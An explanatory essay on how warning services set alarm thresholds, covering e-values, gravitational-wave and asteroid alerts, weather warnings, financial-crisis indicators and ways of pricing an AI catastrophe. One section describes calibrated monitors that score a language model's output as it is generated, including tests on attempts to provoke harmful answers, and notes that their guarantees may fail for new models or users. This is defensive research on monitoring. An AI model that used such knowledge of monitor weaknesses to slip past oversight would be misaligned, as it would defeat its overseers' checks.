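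It is tempting to say that such strong evidence would have passed a stricter test, and to act as though they had chosen that test all along. The usual measure for this is the *p-value*, the probability that noise would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Grünwald shows why the reasoning fails. Suppose a warner has three possible responses, which cost 20, 100 and 500 units if the alarm is false, and wants to lose at most 1 unit per noise case on average. With only the mildest response available, α = 5% meets the limit exactly. Now let the warner choose the most drastic response whose cost, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. Noise triggers the responses 4%, 0.8% and 0.2% of the time, so the average loss is

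0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6 units

That is 2.6 times the limit. In another of his examples, where the evidence affects which response officials consider, it is 3 times the limit. With enough possible responses, the average loss has no upper bound.

Grünwald replaces the p-value with an *e-value*, which is any non-negative measure of evidence whose average under noise is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is one example. The warner picks the most drastic response whose false-alarm loss is no greater than the e-value times the limit. Because the e-value averages at most 1 under noise, the average loss stays within the limit however anyone arrived at the choice. Grünwald also proves that, under mild conditions, every rule that keeps the average loss within the limit without wasting evidence is based on some e-value.

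The flexibility lowers the hit rate. In the office's original quarterly example, a score of 1.645 has a p-value of 5%, enough for the 20-unit response, but a likelihood ratio of only 3.6. To justify that response with the likelihood ratio, the office needs a ratio of 20, which requires a score of 2.5 and lowers its hit rate from 64% to 31%. A score of 3 has a p-value of 0.13%, which seems to justify a 740-unit response, but its likelihood ratio supports only a 55-unit response.

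The warner must still fix the loss limit before seeing the data. Grünwald suggests setting it to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted, but nobody knows how large that loss would be for a catastrophe. The guarantee also covers only losses from false alarms, not those from misses.

E-values also suit repeated looks, because the office can multiply the ones from successive independent scores. If it warns when the product reaches 20, the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long it watches. But in the weekly example, the logarithm of the product falls by 0.5 in an average noise week. After one quiet year it is near −26, and if a danger starts then, it would take about 58 weeks to rise to ln 20. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

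Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, addresses a weakness in the usual guarantee for such procedures, which covers only the average time to a false alarm. A rule with a 90% chance of a false alarm in its first week could still average five years if it otherwise waited fifty years. Ramdas studies *e-detectors*, running measures of evidence that grow on average by at most one unit per period when there is only noise. If the office warns when an e-detector reaches b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t periods is at most t/b. With weekly periods and b set at 260, the chance of a false alarm in a quiet first year is at most 20%, a limit the public can understand more easily than an average over decades.

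### Calibrated monitors for language models

Some AI risks do come with plenty of noise cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) tests monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. A second model, the verifier, gives the output a safety score at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. An alarm at any step of a safe output counts as a false alarm, so the limit on false alarms already allows for repeated checks within one output.

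They calibrated the threshold on labelled examples in two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, and it needs at least 19 safe examples for a 5% limit. The second keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets, which is the kind of guarantee Tong and colleagues give. It needs more data and a more cautious threshold. The researchers compared both with two versions of an "e-valuator", which estimates a likelihood ratio from the whole history of scores.

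In one set of tests, the monitors had to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The other tests used conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and a collection of harmful and harmless single replies.

The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits throughout. They flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than the e-valuators did, although the e-valuators detected more in some tests. One e-valuator is guaranteed in theory to stay within its false-alarm limit at every step, but it exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The guarantee assumes the true likelihood ratio, and the monitor used only an estimate.

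The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful single replies when the verifier was trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations when it was a general-purpose one. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong math solutions, while monitoring based on Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half.

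Schirmer and colleagues had labelled examples of unsafe outputs, so they could cap misses instead of false alarms. Misses stayed within the cap, but strict caps produced many false alarms, especially for Claude.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the monitored outputs come from the same distribution, so they may not hold for a new model or a new kind of user.

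## What have working warning services chosen?

Few warning services say which rule they follow, but their criteria usually resemble one or the other. Physicists who search for gravitational waves limit how often noise may cause an alert, while asteroid monitors act when the probability of impact reaches a fixed level. Weather services and central banks are harder to classify, partly because a wrong warning harms the people who issue it and the people who receive it in different ways.

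### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. When the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors pick up a possible wave, astronomers want to know quickly so they can point telescopes at the source. Search software compares the detector data with a bank of simulated waveforms and gives each match a "false-alarm rate". Physicists use this term for how often noise alone would produce a match at least as good, not for a share of noise cases.

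The LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA collaboration uses two thresholds, according to *Data Analysis*, part of its guide to the alerts. It automatically sends a low-significance alert for any candidate if noise would produce a similar one less than twice a day. It sends a significant alert only if noise would do so less than about once in six months, and members then check the candidate by hand.

The six-month figure allows for several searches running on the same data, each with its own chance to raise a false alarm. In slides from March 2023, LIGO gave the limit for mergers as one false alarm a month. *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers* (2026), which describes one of the searches, gives the threshold as one per N months, where N corrects for the number of chances. With N = 6, six searches that each raise a false alarm every six months will together raise about one a month.

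The detectors record plenty of noise for setting this limit, but the share of alerts that are false also depends on how often black holes merge. *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run* (Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, 2025) reports roughly 250 candidates found in real time between May 2023 and November 2025. One false alarm a month would add up to about 30 over that period, or about 12% of the candidates if all 250 passed the stricter threshold. If mergers were ten times rarer, more than half of the alerts under the same limit would be false.

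The collaboration's one exception is that it may promote a weaker candidate that coincides convincingly with something telescopes have seen, such as a gamma-ray burst or an exploding star. In such cases it judges how likely the event is to be real, as well as how often noise would produce a similar signal.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

Astronomers estimate the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth by working out which orbits fit the observations so far and how likely those orbits are to end in a collision. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, issues a notice when this probability reaches 1%.

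The asteroid 2024 YR4 was first observed by a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). Astronomers thought it was more than 50 metres across. NASA (2025) compared it with the much smaller object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. A month after the first observation, the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1% (IAWN, 2026), which required NASA to notify other US agencies and IAWN to notify international bodies. The notice was the first of its kind, according to WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032*, and it was meant to get astronomers to collect more observations.

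IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4* said that the impact probability could rise to a few tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* records that the committee then agreed when to issue further notices. The triggers included a probability above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, and a fall below 1%, which would be an all-clear.

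2024 YR4's impact probability peaked at 3.1%, according to a UN statement that Gondola reposted. By 24 February 2025 it had fallen to 0.004%, and IAWN gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025). A rise followed by a collapse is common. In The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, chief scientist Bruce Betts explains that new observations shrink the area the asteroid could pass through. While Earth is still inside that area, it takes up a larger share of the space, so the probability rises. The probability drops to zero once the area no longer includes Earth.

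IAWN chose probabilities, not costs, but setting each threshold equal to 1/(1 + R) gives the cost ratio R it implies. R is 99 for the 1% threshold and 9 for the 10% threshold. The expected-cost rule would also set a higher threshold for planning on the ground than for using telescope time, because a false alarm costs more when it leads to planning.

The first notice was a false alarm, but that isn't evidence against the threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, 99 of every 100 notices issued at exactly 1% will be false alarms. Only one of those 100 asteroids is expected to hit. Since one in ten of the asteroids that reach 10% should hit, at most about ten of the 100 should ever reach that level.

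### Weather warnings and whose losses they reflect

Many weather services issue several levels of warning, so they need more than one threshold. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extended the expected-cost rule to any number of levels. They illustrated it with the four colours that the UK Met Office uses and four categories of rainfall. This is their loss table for a typical member of the public, with invented values:

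| Warning | Very low rainfall | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each entry is the cost of precautions plus the damage they don't prevent. A red warning leads to precautions that cost 25 units and prevent all the damage. For each colour, the forecaster multiplies each loss in the row by the probability of that rainfall and adds the results, then picks the colour with the lowest total.

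Economou and colleagues also wrote a table for the forecaster, whose losses are embarrassment. A red warning before very low rainfall costs the forecaster 70 units, against 25 for the public. A green before high rainfall costs 100, and a forecast of exactly the right level costs nothing. The two tables give different thresholds. In the simplest case, where rainfall will be either very low or high, they are:

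| Colour | Probability of high rainfall at which the public's losses favour it | Probability at which the forecaster's losses favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 8% | never |
| Amber | 31% | 36% |
| Red | 59% | 67% |

At a 30% chance of high rainfall, the public would want a yellow warning and the forecaster would prefer to stay at green.

Economou and colleagues applied both loss tables to 12-hour rainfall totals in the English county of Devon. They estimated the probabilities from the winter of 2012–13 and tested the warnings on the following winter. The three highest of eight forecast categories called for a red warning under the public's losses, and none did under the forecaster's. A Met Office tool for suggesting warnings issued one red all winter, which is closer to the result under the forecaster's losses. This shows that the tool would suit a cautious member of the public badly,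 but because both tables are invented, it doesn't show that the Met Office was protecting its reputation.

The tool looked up the likelihood and severity of each kind of weather in a grid and took the highest resulting colour. Economou and colleagues call such a rule heuristic, because nobody derived it from stated losses, and they say no loss table would make it the best choice. A four-colour rule may not correspond to any consistent set of values, whereas a single threshold always implies a cost ratio. The tool also overestimated the probability of heavy rain by setting it equal to the share of its 51 simulations that showed heavy rain. Recalibrating the probabilities reduced losses.

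### If false alarms make people stop responding

The calculations so far assume that the public responds to every warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) dropped this assumption in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They began by assigning costs to the fable. Responding costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. By the cost–loss rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his cries might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

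Let q be the share of people who respond to a warning. If q is constant, the best threshold doesn't change, because those who respond still gain from warnings above it and lose from warnings below it. But if a lower threshold brings more false alarms and so reduces q, the service has a reason to raise the threshold.

Roulston and Smith first assumed that q equals the threshold, w, so that a service that warns at 30% gets a response from 30% of people. They also assumed that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. If precautions cost almost nothing, the share of losses that warnings prevent is then

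w × (1 − w²)

The first factor is the share of people who respond, and the second is the share of losses that occur after a warning. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of losses because hardly anyone responds. A threshold of 90% prevents 17% because most losses occur without a warning. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38% of losses. For the villagers, whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss, the best threshold is 59%.

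When Roulston and Smith were writing, the UK's National Severe Weather Warning Service used a probability threshold of 60% for its early warnings. The cost–loss rule would suggest a much lower threshold, since severe weather often does far more damage than precautions cost. Roulston and Smith proposed that the public's imperfect response to warnings might justify the higher one.

The match with 58% depends heavily on the assumption about forecasts. For severe weather, forecasts of 90% are much less common than forecasts of 10%, so Roulston and Smith repeated the analysis with high probabilities exponentially rarer than low ones. If the average forecast is 10% and q still equals w, the best threshold for nearly free precautions falls to about 16%. That threshold prevents about 8% of losses, while a threshold of 60% would prevent only 1%.

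A 60% threshold can still be best for rare events if people are much less tolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled this by setting q to w^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance, and thought the UK threshold might imply a λ above 3. With λ = 3, only about 22% of people would respond to warnings issued at 60%. Even then, raising the threshold to allow for this would reduce expected costs by less than 5%. People this intolerant respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never occur.

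The adjustment helps most when high forecasts are common and people are only slightly intolerant. If precautions cost 1% of the loss and λ is about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30% instead of 1%, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half.

These numbers all depend on a response curve that Roulston and Smith chose for convenience, and they said the real relationship is poorly understood. In their simplest version, if all forecast probabilities are equally common, only about 21% of warnings issued at a threshold of 58% are false, yet 42% of people ignore them. Economou and colleagues cite an argument that people may keep trusting a service after false alarms if they understand why it raised them. In that case, explaining the warnings might do more good than raising the threshold.

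### Loss functions for financial crises

To predict financial crises, economists estimate a probability from indicators such as credit growth and asset prices, then choose the level at which to warn. In *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, Detragiache and Demirgüç-Kunt (1999) proposed basing that level on how the decision-maker weighs missed crises against false alarms. They suggested using the system as a preliminary screen, to save on precautions. In the World Bank edition of the paper, they reported that the system would have missed the 1997 banking crises in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea, but would have clearly predicted Jamaica's in 1996.

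Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, expressed the preferences as a single number, θ, between 0 and 1:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

A central banker who never warns has a loss of θ, and one who always warns has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if using it gives a lower loss than either.

Alessi and Detken thought most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, though the financial crisis then under way might have raised it. A central banker who misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one who ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger. Even a correct warning may bring criticism, since nobody sees the crash it prevented.

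To minimise this loss, the central banker should warn when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − θ)/θ, whatever the base rate. θ is therefore not a cost ratio, and the R implied by a given θ rises as crises become rarer, as it does with a fixed false-alarm cap. The office from earlier sections, with an R of 10 and a base rate of 2%, would have a θ of only 0.17, so it would appear to care mostly about false alarms even though it treats a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm.

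Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, added the base rate, p, so that the weights apply to individual errors:

loss = μ × p × miss rate + (1 − μ) × (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Here μ is the cost of one miss and 1 − μ is the cost of one false alarm. These costs give the expected-cost rule with R = μ/(1 − μ). If μ is 0.8, R is 4, so the policymaker should warn when the probability of a crisis exceeds 20%.

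When the loss function includes the base rate, never warning gives a small loss if crises are rare. If 2% of quarters come before a crisis and μ is 0.5, a policymaker who never warns has a loss of 0.01. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, use the better of always warning and never warning as the benchmark that a model must beat. An early-warning model for rare crises is therefore unlikely to be useful unless the policymaker considers a miss much worse than a false alarm.

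Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's version is too sensitive to small changes in the preference parameter and hard to use for policy. With the office's figures, raising μ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the best false-alarm rate from 7% to 26%, while raising θ by the same amount from 0.5 raises it only from 16% to 18%. But a μ of 0.95 means that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.99 means 99 times. A fivefold change in that ratio ought to move the criterion, and the change in μ looks small only because μ can't go above 1.

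In practice, the two versions often give about the same threshold. Economists commonly set μ close to the share of quiet quarters, which is around 80% in most samples. The cost ratio then roughly equals the odds against a crisis, so the threshold is close to the one given by θ = 0.5.

### Thresholds fitted to past crises

After choosing μ, economists usually search past data for the threshold that would have produced the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, argue that this search fits the threshold to noise. They simulated indicators that had no connection to crises, so the true usefulness of any threshold was zero. The "best" threshold still had an apparent usefulness of 0.055 with 100 observations and 0.003 with 10,000.

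They proposed fixing the threshold in advance at 1 − μ, which equals 1/(1 + R). The past data then affect the estimated probability of a crisis but not the threshold. They also proposed weighting pre-crisis and quiet quarters differently when estimating the model, then warning when the estimated probability exceeds 50%.

Their main test used an existing model of systemic financial crises, with 14 indicators for 28 countries. They re-estimated it every quarter from spring 2005 to spring 2009, using only the information available at the time, and tried to identify the six quarters before a crisis. With μ at 0.8, the optimised threshold moved between 13% and 28%, and its changes were not systematically related to how often crises occurred. The preset threshold stayed at 20%. Under the optimised threshold, a country with a steady 20% risk could have gone in and out of warning even though its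 economy had not changed.

The first three rows show their results for μ = 0.8, counting each country's quarters separately. The last row follows from their figures.

| Method | Pre-crisis quarters caught, out of 164 | False alarms, out of 187 quiet quarters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimised on past data | 104 | 132 | 0.212 |
| Preferences included in the estimation | 113 | 128 | 0.189 |
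| Threshold preset at 20% | 117 | 146 | 0.190 |
| Warning in every quarter | 164 | 187 | 0.107 |

Both proposals beat the optimised threshold here, and in Hong Kong they would have given a warning a year earlier. But constant warnings would have beaten all three methods. The test period included the run-up to the global financial crisis, so pre-crisis quarters were much more common than in the data used to build the model.

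The evidence for better performance is weaker than the evidence for stability. The preset threshold had a lower loss than the optimised one for two of the four values of μ that Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested, and a higher loss for the other two. In simulations where the indicators predicted crises, the preset threshold had the lower loss slightly more than half the time, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The margin tended to be larger when the optimised threshold had the higher loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz claimed improved performance in a 2017 working paper, but only "similar or better" performance in the published version.

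A preset threshold also depends more on accurate probabilities than an optimised one does. If crises come in clusters, the model may estimate the probabilities badly. Optimising the threshold can partly compensate for these errors, but the threshold then also responds to noise.

### Conditions that favour each rule

The asteroid network uses a probability rather than a limit on false alarms, even though damaging impacts are far rarer than the black-hole mergers that physicists detect every few days. The rarity of a danger therefore does not by itself determine which rule a service chooses. The network can use a probability because astronomers agree on how to calculate one. Three separate centres, in the United States and Europe, calculated the same figure of 0.004% for 2024 YR4.

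A limit on false alarms suits gravitational-wave searches because the detectors record plenty of noise from which to estimate the false-alarm rate. Astronomers with different telescopes can also decide for themselves which alerts to follow up, so they don't have to agree on how bad it is to miss a merger.

A service with good probabilities won't necessarily use the expected-cost rule. The Met Office had long records and daily feedback, but its tool still used a grid that nobody had derived from losses. Economists had much worse data but adopted explicit loss functions, and their models did badly when the base rate changed.

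Services that act on weak evidence have usually chosen a response that takes few resources. A low-significance gravitational-wave alert goes out without a human check, a 1% chance of an asteroid impact leads to more observations, and Detragiache and Demirgüç-Kunt wanted a crisis signal to serve as a first screen. A service with several levels of response can set a low threshold for the first and higher ones for the rest. A service that can only stay quiet or raise a full alarm has to use the same threshold for looking more closely and for taking expensive precautions.

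## What if the cost of a missed catastrophe cannot be stated?

Economists who set μ at 0.8 are saying that a missed financial crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm. There is no agreed figure of this kind for an AI catastrophe. Someone who says that its cost "can't be quantified" could mean any of these:

- The loss lies somewhere in a wide range. The warner can often decide without knowing where.
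- The loss has no upper limit. The expected-cost rule then calls for a warning on any evidence at all.
- The loss can't be compared with ordinary costs, so the cost ratio R doesn't exist.
- People disagree about the loss, so there are many cost ratios and no agreed way to choose one.

### Break-even analysis

If the probability of danger given the evidence is 1%, a warning is worthwhile whenever R is above 99. An office that thinks R is somewhere between 200 and a million should warn, and it has no reason to narrow the range. In this method, called *break-even analysis*, the warner finds the value of R at which the decision would change, then asks only whether the true value is higher or lower.

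For the office with a 2% base rate and a separation of 2, the break-even values are:

| Score | Probability of danger | Warn if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 0.9 |
| 1.645 | 6.9% | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2% | 49 |
| 0 | 0.28% | 362 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 2,675 |

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommends the method for regulators who know the limits of a cost or benefit but can't assign probabilities within them. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it.

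Break-even analysis doesn't help when the break-even value falls inside the range. If the office knows only that R is between 10 and 1,000, it should warn at any score above 1.79 and stay quiet at any score below −0.51. About 66% of noise quarters fall between those scores. Narrowing the range to 50–200 would reduce that share to 22%.

If the office is willing to put probabilities on different values of R, it can use the average R, because expected cost is linear in R. High values dominate this average. A 1% chance that R is a million adds 10,000 to it.

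### Two attempts to price the loss

Two recent estimates start from the *value of a statistical life*, which government agencies calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the value is $10 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses that figure. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). His model compares the consumption people give up over ten years with the lives they expect to save at the end. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

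Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% makes zero the best choice. Deciding how much to spend therefore requires an estimate of the risk as well as a value of life. Jones considers 1% conservative, since the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

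Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluate a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation has these steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
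2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The 0.1-point reduction is their own judgement, but on their cautious figures the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points.

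Both estimates concern spending on prevention, but Jones's figures also give a rough cost ratio for a warning. Suppose a false alarm led to restrictions costing $3,400 per person, or 4% of a year's GDP, about what the United States lost in the Covid-19 pandemic. If a correct warning halved the chance that the catastrophe would kill everyone, R would be about 1,470, and the office should warn when the probability of danger exceeded 0.07%. If a correct warning reduced that chance by only 1%, R would be about 28 and the threshold would be 3.4%.

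Neither baseline gives any value to future generations. If Jones adds a future population as large as today's, with lives worth twice as much, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act on the view that the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and they argue that no democracy could sustain it. Their position is a judgement about which losses a government may count, so it doesn't show that the loss is small.

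### A loss with no upper limit

As R grows, the warning threshold, 1/(1 + R), falls towards zero. Every score in the example leaves some chance of danger, so an office with an unlimited R should warn every quarter, and its indicator would be useless.

Strictly speaking, an infinite loss doesn't justify even that. If a warning halved the chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss would still be infinite with or without the warning, so the expected-cost rule couldn't be used to choose between warning and not warning.

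Expected loss can also be infinite even when the loss from every possible catastrophe is finite. Suppose that catastrophes ten times worse are always five times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that something like this happens whenever people must learn about extreme outcomes from limited data. His result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. That unit would be most valuable if they were destitute by then.

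If future economic growth follows a bell curve of unknown width, the forecast becomes a Student t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. In the bad tail, the probability of a collapse falls fairly slowly as the collapse gets worse, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. Their product grows without limit, so the amount people should give up today for an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, and more data never makes it finite.

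To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under future consumption, set by a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. The floor is 1% of today's consumption if the parameter is 100 times annual consumption, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Under his theorem, the amount people should give up grows without limit as the parameter does, however much data they have. Weitzman called this a "generalized precautionary principle" but said he didn't know how much more caution it justified. He listed runaway computer systems among other possible disasters it might apply to, though he found climate change much more worrying.

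For a warner, Weitzman's parameter has much the same role as the numerator of R. The theorem shows that cost–benefit analysis may depend mainly on a number nobody knows, but the warner still has to estimate the numerator.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Weitzman's assumptions lead to absurd choices. Under them, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption, even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. He thought it more realistic to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also showed that fat tails alone don't make the expected loss infinite, since that also depends on how quickly suffering increases as consumption falls. *Testing the dismal theorem* finds that climate damage estimates from two of three widely used models don't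 support the theorem, while those from the third do at low discount rates.

Nordhaus also noted that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their size shouldn't affect what anyone does. The same is true of warnings, because R counts only the loss that a warning could avert. But this makes R finite only when a warning has no chance of averting the worst outcomes, since even a one-in-a-million chance of averting an unlimited loss has unlimited expected value.

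Another way to avoid unlimited caution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Weitzman objected that any such cutoff is arbitrary. In a warning problem with an unlimited R, the cutoff becomes the criterion. An office that ignored dangers below 0.1% and warned of all others would act like one with an R of 999 and raise false alarms in 69% of noise quarters. The ignored risks also add up. A danger that stayed just below 0.1% in each of 1,000 quarters would have about a 63% chance of happening at least once.

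In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one serious fault. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of something enormously better. *Timid* theories may recommend passing up any potential gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories are inconsistent, because they can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

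A similar problem arises with losses. Suppose an office would order an evacuation for a 10% chance of some disaster. It seems the office should do at least as much for a 9.9% chance of a disaster ten times worse. After 1,000 such steps, each lowering the probability by 1% of its value, it would order an evacuation for a chance of about one in 230,000. If the office counts only people alive now, the chain ends early, because a disaster that kills a million people can become ten times worse only three times before the deaths would exceed the world's population. If it also counts everyone who might ever live, the chain can continue much further. The choice between a bounded and an unbounded R therefore depends partly on whom the office counts.

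### Losses that can't be traded against ordinary costs

Some people think that no amount of income lost to false alarms could be as bad as human extinction. *Lexical utility* represents this view. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The warner first chooses the policy with the lowest risk of catastrophe, and considers ordinary losses only to break ties.

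In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) used such utilities to restate the philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Steel's book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, his version combines three ideas: scientific uncertainty shouldn't paralyse decisions; a recommendation should state what harm it concerns, how much must be known about that harm, and what precaution follows; and the precaution should be proportionate.

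The knowledge requirement corresponds to the warning criterion. Lexical utility alone would set it as low as possible, because every additional warning in the example slightly reduces the chance of missing a catastrophe. The office would then warn every quarter, as it would if R were infinite. To avoid this, someone must decide which risks are too small to count or what response is proportionate. Either decision requires the comparison that lexical utility was supposed to avoid.

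Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that precautionary principles are difficult to combine with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that the lexical model satisfies every axiom of expected-utility theory except continuity, which requires that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome be no worse than some ordinary loss. He also notes that precautionary rules may permit each of several chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact, so a risk manager would need to know all past and future decisions before approving one chemical.

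The lexical view works better when false alarms can also contribute to catastrophes. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extended the model to several catastrophic risks. Suppose a correct warning has a 50% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, while a false alarm delays medical research and has a 0.1% chance of leading to an equally bad pandemic. R is then about 500, and nobody has to put a value on either catastrophe. But the two probabilities may be as hard to estimate as that value.

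Other people can't weigh catastrophe against ordinary costs at all, rather than ranking it above them. Suppose a panel has no preference between a policy with 5% false alarms and 36% misses and another with 16% of each. If it considered the two exactly equal, it would prefer the first policy once that policy's false alarms fell to 4.9%, with misses unchanged. If it still has no preference after that change, its preferences are *incomplete*. The Lindley–Savage argument may then not apply, because it starts from two policies that the warner considers equally good.

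A panel with incomplete preferences can still reject any policy that is worse on both errors than another available policy, but its preferences may not help it choose a point on the ROC curve. The panel might switch from 5% false alarms and 36% misses to 16% of each, and later to 5% false alarms and 37% misses. It could see nothing wrong with either switch, yet end up with more misses and no fewer false alarms than it started with. Choosing one criterion and keeping it would prevent this, which is a reason to fix α, though not at 5% in particular.

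People who disagree about the loss can each still apply the expected-cost rule. Two advisers who put R at 10 and 1,000 will give the same advice whenever the probability of danger is below 0.1% or above 9.1%. Between those probabilities, a single alarm can't satisfy both. Using the ordinary average of their ratios, 505, would give a false-alarm rate of 57%, while using the geometric mean, 100, would give 26%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either average, so someone needs the authority to choose.

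### What a fixed false-alarm cap hides

The office can apply a 5% cap on false alarms without knowing R, but the cost of using the cap still depends on R. The table shows the average cost per quarter at a 2% base rate, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| True R | Cost with a 5% cap | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
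| 1,000 | 7.27 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 72.3 | 0.96 | 75 |

The cap's expected cost is almost the same as the best criterion's when R is 10, but nine times as high when R is 1,000, with nearly all of that cost coming from missed dangers.

Overestimating R does only limited harm. If an office acts as if R were 1,000 when it is 10, its cost is 0.68 units a quarter instead of 0.12. Even warning every quarter would cost only 0.98 units, whatever R is, while the cost of the 5% cap grows without limit as R increases. An office that is very unsure of R should therefore lean towards warning too often. This advice is much weaker if people stop responding after many false alarms.

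The cap's performance also depends on the base rate. If the danger had only a 0.02% chance each quarter, a 5% cap would be close to the best choice at an R of 1,000. A warner who chooses 5% therefore still implicitly judges the loss, though the cap may have other advantages, such as letting outsiders check it.

### Planning for the worst case

A warner who knows neither the base rate nor the loss may prefer the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Statisticians call it *minimax* when they measure costs instead of benefits.

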